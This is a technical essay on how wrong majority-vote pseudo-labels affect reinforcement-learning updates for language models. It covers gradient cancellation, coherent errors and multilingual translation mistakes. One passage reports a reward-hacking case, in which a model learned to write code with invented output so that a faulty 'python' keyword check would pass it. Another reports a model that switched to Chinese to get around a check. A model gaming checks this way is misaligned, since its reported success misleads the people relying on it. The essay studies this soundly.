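Each training step adds up the gradients from all the questions in a batch and changes the model's parameters once. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the resulting change in a question's output came from its own gradient. The share was 0.09 to 0.38 percent for two Qwen3 models with batches of 64 or 128 questions, and 0.83 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with batches of 64. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question in any one step. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the researchers estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82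 percent of them.

Wrong pseudo-labels turn the update further off course when their errors point in the same direction. Suppose each of 100 questions has a gold-label gradient of length 1 pointing east. Forty of the questions have wrong pseudo-labels, each of which adds an error of length 1 pointing north or south. If the directions are random, the errors mostly cancel and leave a total of about √40, or 6, which turns the update by about 4 degrees. If all 40 errors point north, they add up to 40 and turn it by 22 degrees. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, random errors turn the update by only 0.4 degrees, while errors that all point north still turn it by 22.

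For B vectors with a typical length s and an average alignment ρ between pairs, the length of the sum is given by

‖Σ v‖² = B s² (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

When ρ is zero, the sum grows with the square root of B. When ρ is positive, it grows in proportion to B once B is much larger than 1/ρ. Errors with a positive ρ are called coherent, meaning they push the parameters in the same direction on many questions.

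### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_gold + E,

where G_gold is the gold-label update and E is at right angles to it. The shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the gold-label update that the vote fails to deliver. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is

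(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²).

In the run described above, β was 0.02 and R was 0.24, which gives the angle of 14 degrees. Shrinkage alone shortens the step without changing its direction, much like a lower learning rate.

If a fraction ε of the questions have wrong labels, and the errors are as long as the gold-label gradients, then

R² = ε (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g),

where ρ_e is the alignment of the errors and ρ_g that of the gold-label gradients. Suppose 30 percent of the labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.22 with 256 questions and 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors are as coherent as the gold-label gradients, R is 0.35 and 0.31, and no batch size can bring it below 0.30.

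### Measurements on five models

Two gold-label updates computed from different questions are far from parallel, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into two halves and compared the majority-vote update on one half with the gold-label update on the other. They used the agreement between two gold-label updates as the benchmark.

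| Model | Cosine, gold and gold | Cosine, vote and gold | Cosine, vote and gold, corrected for sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column gives the estimated cosine for an unlimited number of questions. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction on average, and values slightly above 1 come from sampling error. The estimates for the Llama models are less precise, with intervals from about 0.92 to 1.07.

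The vote's errors on different questions were almost unrelated. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions where the majority answer was wrong, the average cosine similarity between two questions' gold-label gradients was 0.0066. The average for the vote's errors was 0.0002, no higher than for a purely random reward.

These comparisons leave out questions that every rollout got right or every rollout got wrong, since gold labels give no learning signal there. But when every rollout is wrong, the majority vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base made the majority-vote update 1.62 times as long as the gold-label one, up from 1.14, but didn't clearly change its average direction. Questions that every rollout gets wrong would probably make up a larger share of the batch in a language the model handles badly.

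### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the gold-label rewards for a fixed set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version, they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows the corrected cosine between each resulting update and the true gold-label update.

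| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the rewards, where ε is below one half, shrinks the expected update to 1 − 2ε of its original size without changing its direction. With 30 percent flipped, 40 percent of the update remains. Flipping the same share according to response length turns the update slightly away from the correct one. The majority vote gave the wrong reward to 7.5 percent of these responses, and the corrected cosine between its update and the correct one was 0.997.

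These cosines describe single updates, but full training runs show a similar contrast. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty checks. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. When the check accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct check. An error that is rare at first can become common if the model learns to trigger it, so a measurement before training might not reveal the danger.

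Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are less optimistic about wrong labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on labels taken from its own wrong answers, after removing the 16 percent that turned out to be correct or had other problems. Training on only wrong labels left accuracy on MATH-500 9 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the model merely for putting its answer in a box. Over five benchmarks, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100 percent.

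This is consistent with the idea that errors cancel, because cancellation can only uncover a signal that correct labels supply, and there is little signal if every label is wrong. Zhu and Kang also went through the data three times, so they trained on the same wrong labels repeatedly. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps, using at most 6,656 of about 29,000 problems.

How much error a model tolerates also depends on its earlier training. Rahman and colleagues replaced some gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30 percent had little effect in most of their tests. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even with 70 percent replaced, while Llama did worse at 50 percent and above.

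### Why gold labels still finish ahead

Majority-vote training and training with gold labels made nearly identical updates at each step but did not produce equally good models. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues took a majority vote over 64 responses to each MATH-500 problem. The share of correct majority answers had risen from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with majority-vote training and to 84.5 percent with gold labels. In an earlier comparison, doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't clearly narrow the gap, so poor averaging within a batch is probably not the main cause of the gap.

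Small errors may instead build up from one step to the next. The average cosine between the vote's errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the gold-label gradients. Over the nine steps measured, the vote's errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. A bias this small could matter over hundreds of steps and might contribute to the later collapse seen in other runs, but nine steps are too few to show that.

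### What a model can learn from wrong votes

Accuracy on other problems improved even when He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems with wrong votes. They chose problems on which a wrong answer won the vote with more than 40 percent of 64 responses. Training used only eight rollouts per problem, so the right answer won one or two votes by chance in the early steps. Nearly all the other pseudo-labels were wrong.

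They also trained the model on six problems, one at a time, rewarding confident responses. On each problem, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Even so, the model's answers to two problems it wasn't trained on changed from wrong to right.

Errors on different questions can't cancel when training uses only one question. A more likely explanation is that a response with a wrong final answer can still show useful habits, such as a readable format or orderly steps. The update reinforces those habits along with the wrong answer, and the habits help on other problems, which the wrong answer mostly doesn't affect. Zhu and Kang's comparison suggests that much of this benefit may come from format.

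Wilson and colleagues used a Qwen model in all their full training runs, and He and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for gold labels. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. An improvement in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the labels taught it any mathematics.

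### Errors that could recur across languages

The gradient measurements are from voting within a single language, so applying them to agreement between languages is an inference. That inference suggests that the number of wrong English answers matters less than whether they come from the same mistake.

An isolated mistake in English is probably harmless. Suppose the model adds 17 and 25 in one English solution and gets 41, which becomes the pseudo-label for the Swahili rollouts. If none of them ends in 41, they all receive the same low reward, and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) makes this argument for speech recognition, where one model labels recordings for another. The argument relies on the two models rarely making exactly the same mistake, and a single model answering in two languages probably repeats its own mistakes more often.

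Translation errors can be isolated or systematic. In the German version of MGSM, Peter and colleagues found that "Tuesday" had become "Thursday" in one problem, but most models still solved it. In another, an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon now cost "5 times less". If a model always translated the phrase this way, the answer would change in every problem that used it. With English answers as the standard, German rollouts would earn the reward only by treating "5 times less" as subtraction, so each of these problems would teach the model the same wrong meaning.

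Units could cause similar trouble. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Danish translation that changed 2 miles to 3 kilometers, and another that changed 200 acres to 200 hectares, an area about 2.5 times as large. For *PolyMath* (2025), annotators checked GPT-4o's translations of mathematics problems and found content errors in almost every language. Their counts don't show how often the same error was repeated, which is what matters here.

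A program that misreads a number format, such as the parser that reads a French "2.000" as 2, makes the same error every time. This may do less lasting harm than it seems, because the policy can learn to write numbers in a format the program reads correctly. When Egashira and colleagues rejected correct answers in a common format, the model stopped using that format and training was only delayed. But a model can also adapt to a faulty check in a harmful way. Gupta and Joshi report that a model whose correct English answers were rejected learned to answer in Chinese.

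A misconception common in English text is probably the most serious case, because it can lead to the same wrong answer in both languages. Suppose a car travels somewhere at 60 kilometers per hour and returns by the same road at 40. Its average speed is 48, but a model that averages the two speeds will answer 50. If it does so in both English and Swahili, the answers match and earn the full reward. Every problem of this kind then reinforces the same faulty method.

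Adding languages provides less averaging than the number of prompts suggests. Elhady and colleagues used 320 prompts in each step of their run, but these were ten versions each of 32 questions, and a wrong answer that wins the pooled tally can affect all ten versions of its question. They also split each step into updates of 64 prompts, each covering at most 32 different questions. Wilson and colleagues estimated on three models that the shared signal overtakes question-specific noise at 37 to 66 questions. The useful signal also repeats across translations, so it is hard to predict how the repetition changes the balance between signal and error.

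One remedy, from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to reward frequent answers but exclude the answer's own tokens from the update, so that training changes only the reasoning and the format around them. This blocks the most direct way for the model to learn to give the same answer to every question. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3 percent over nine tests with the full method, 41.4 with a majority vote and 43.9 with gold labels. The remedy would do little against the mistake about average speed, because that error is in the reasoning.

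### How to test for coherent errors

Researchers could test these possibilities by comparing the gradients that agreement rewards and gold-label rewards produce on the same multilingual rollouts. They would need questions with known answers, such as those in GSM8K, and translations made by the model being tested. They could compute each rollout's gradient once and store it in compressed form, as Wilson and colleagues did. They could then weight the stored gradients by each reward in turn and compare the resulting updates.

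When the researchers split the data, they should keep all translations of a question in the same half. Otherwise the same questions would appear in both halves, making the two updates look more alike than they should. A corrected cosine near 1 would suggest that the errors cancel, while a value clearly below 1 would show that some errors share a direction.

To find the source, the researchers could group the errors by translated phrase, number format or type of problem, and check whether the errors within a group are more aligned than those of a random reward. Repeating the comparison with human translations would show how much comes from mistranslation. They should also report the questions that every rollout got wrong, and repeat the test during training, because the policy may learn to trigger an error that was rare at first.

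### Why a single question can still lock in

Even when errors cancel across a batch, the model can still become fixed on wrong answers to individual questions. Cancellation protects the model's behavior on other questions, and it works best when each batch contains new questions. In a small training set, the same question appears many times, often with the same wrong pseudo-label. If its error pushes the model in the same direction each time, 600 repetitions have 600 times the effect of a single error, while 600 unrelated errors of the same size would have only about 24 times the effect of one.

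This fits what He and colleagues saw on their 32 problems, where the wrong answers became entrenched while accuracy elsewhere improved. Small batches make this worse. With eight questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for 3 to 10 percent of the change in its output on the Qwen3 models, and for about 30 percent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Elhady and colleagues went through their 1,000 questions about five times, so training could reinforce a wrong target several times.

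Wilson and colleagues recommend new and varied questions, with labels from the current policy's votes. Taking the votes from the frozen original model instead keeps an early error from winning further votes. In their test, the frozen model's labels were nearly as accurate as the current policy's (33 percent correct instead of 35), but they delivered only 63 percent of the gold-label update, compared with 98 percent for current votes.
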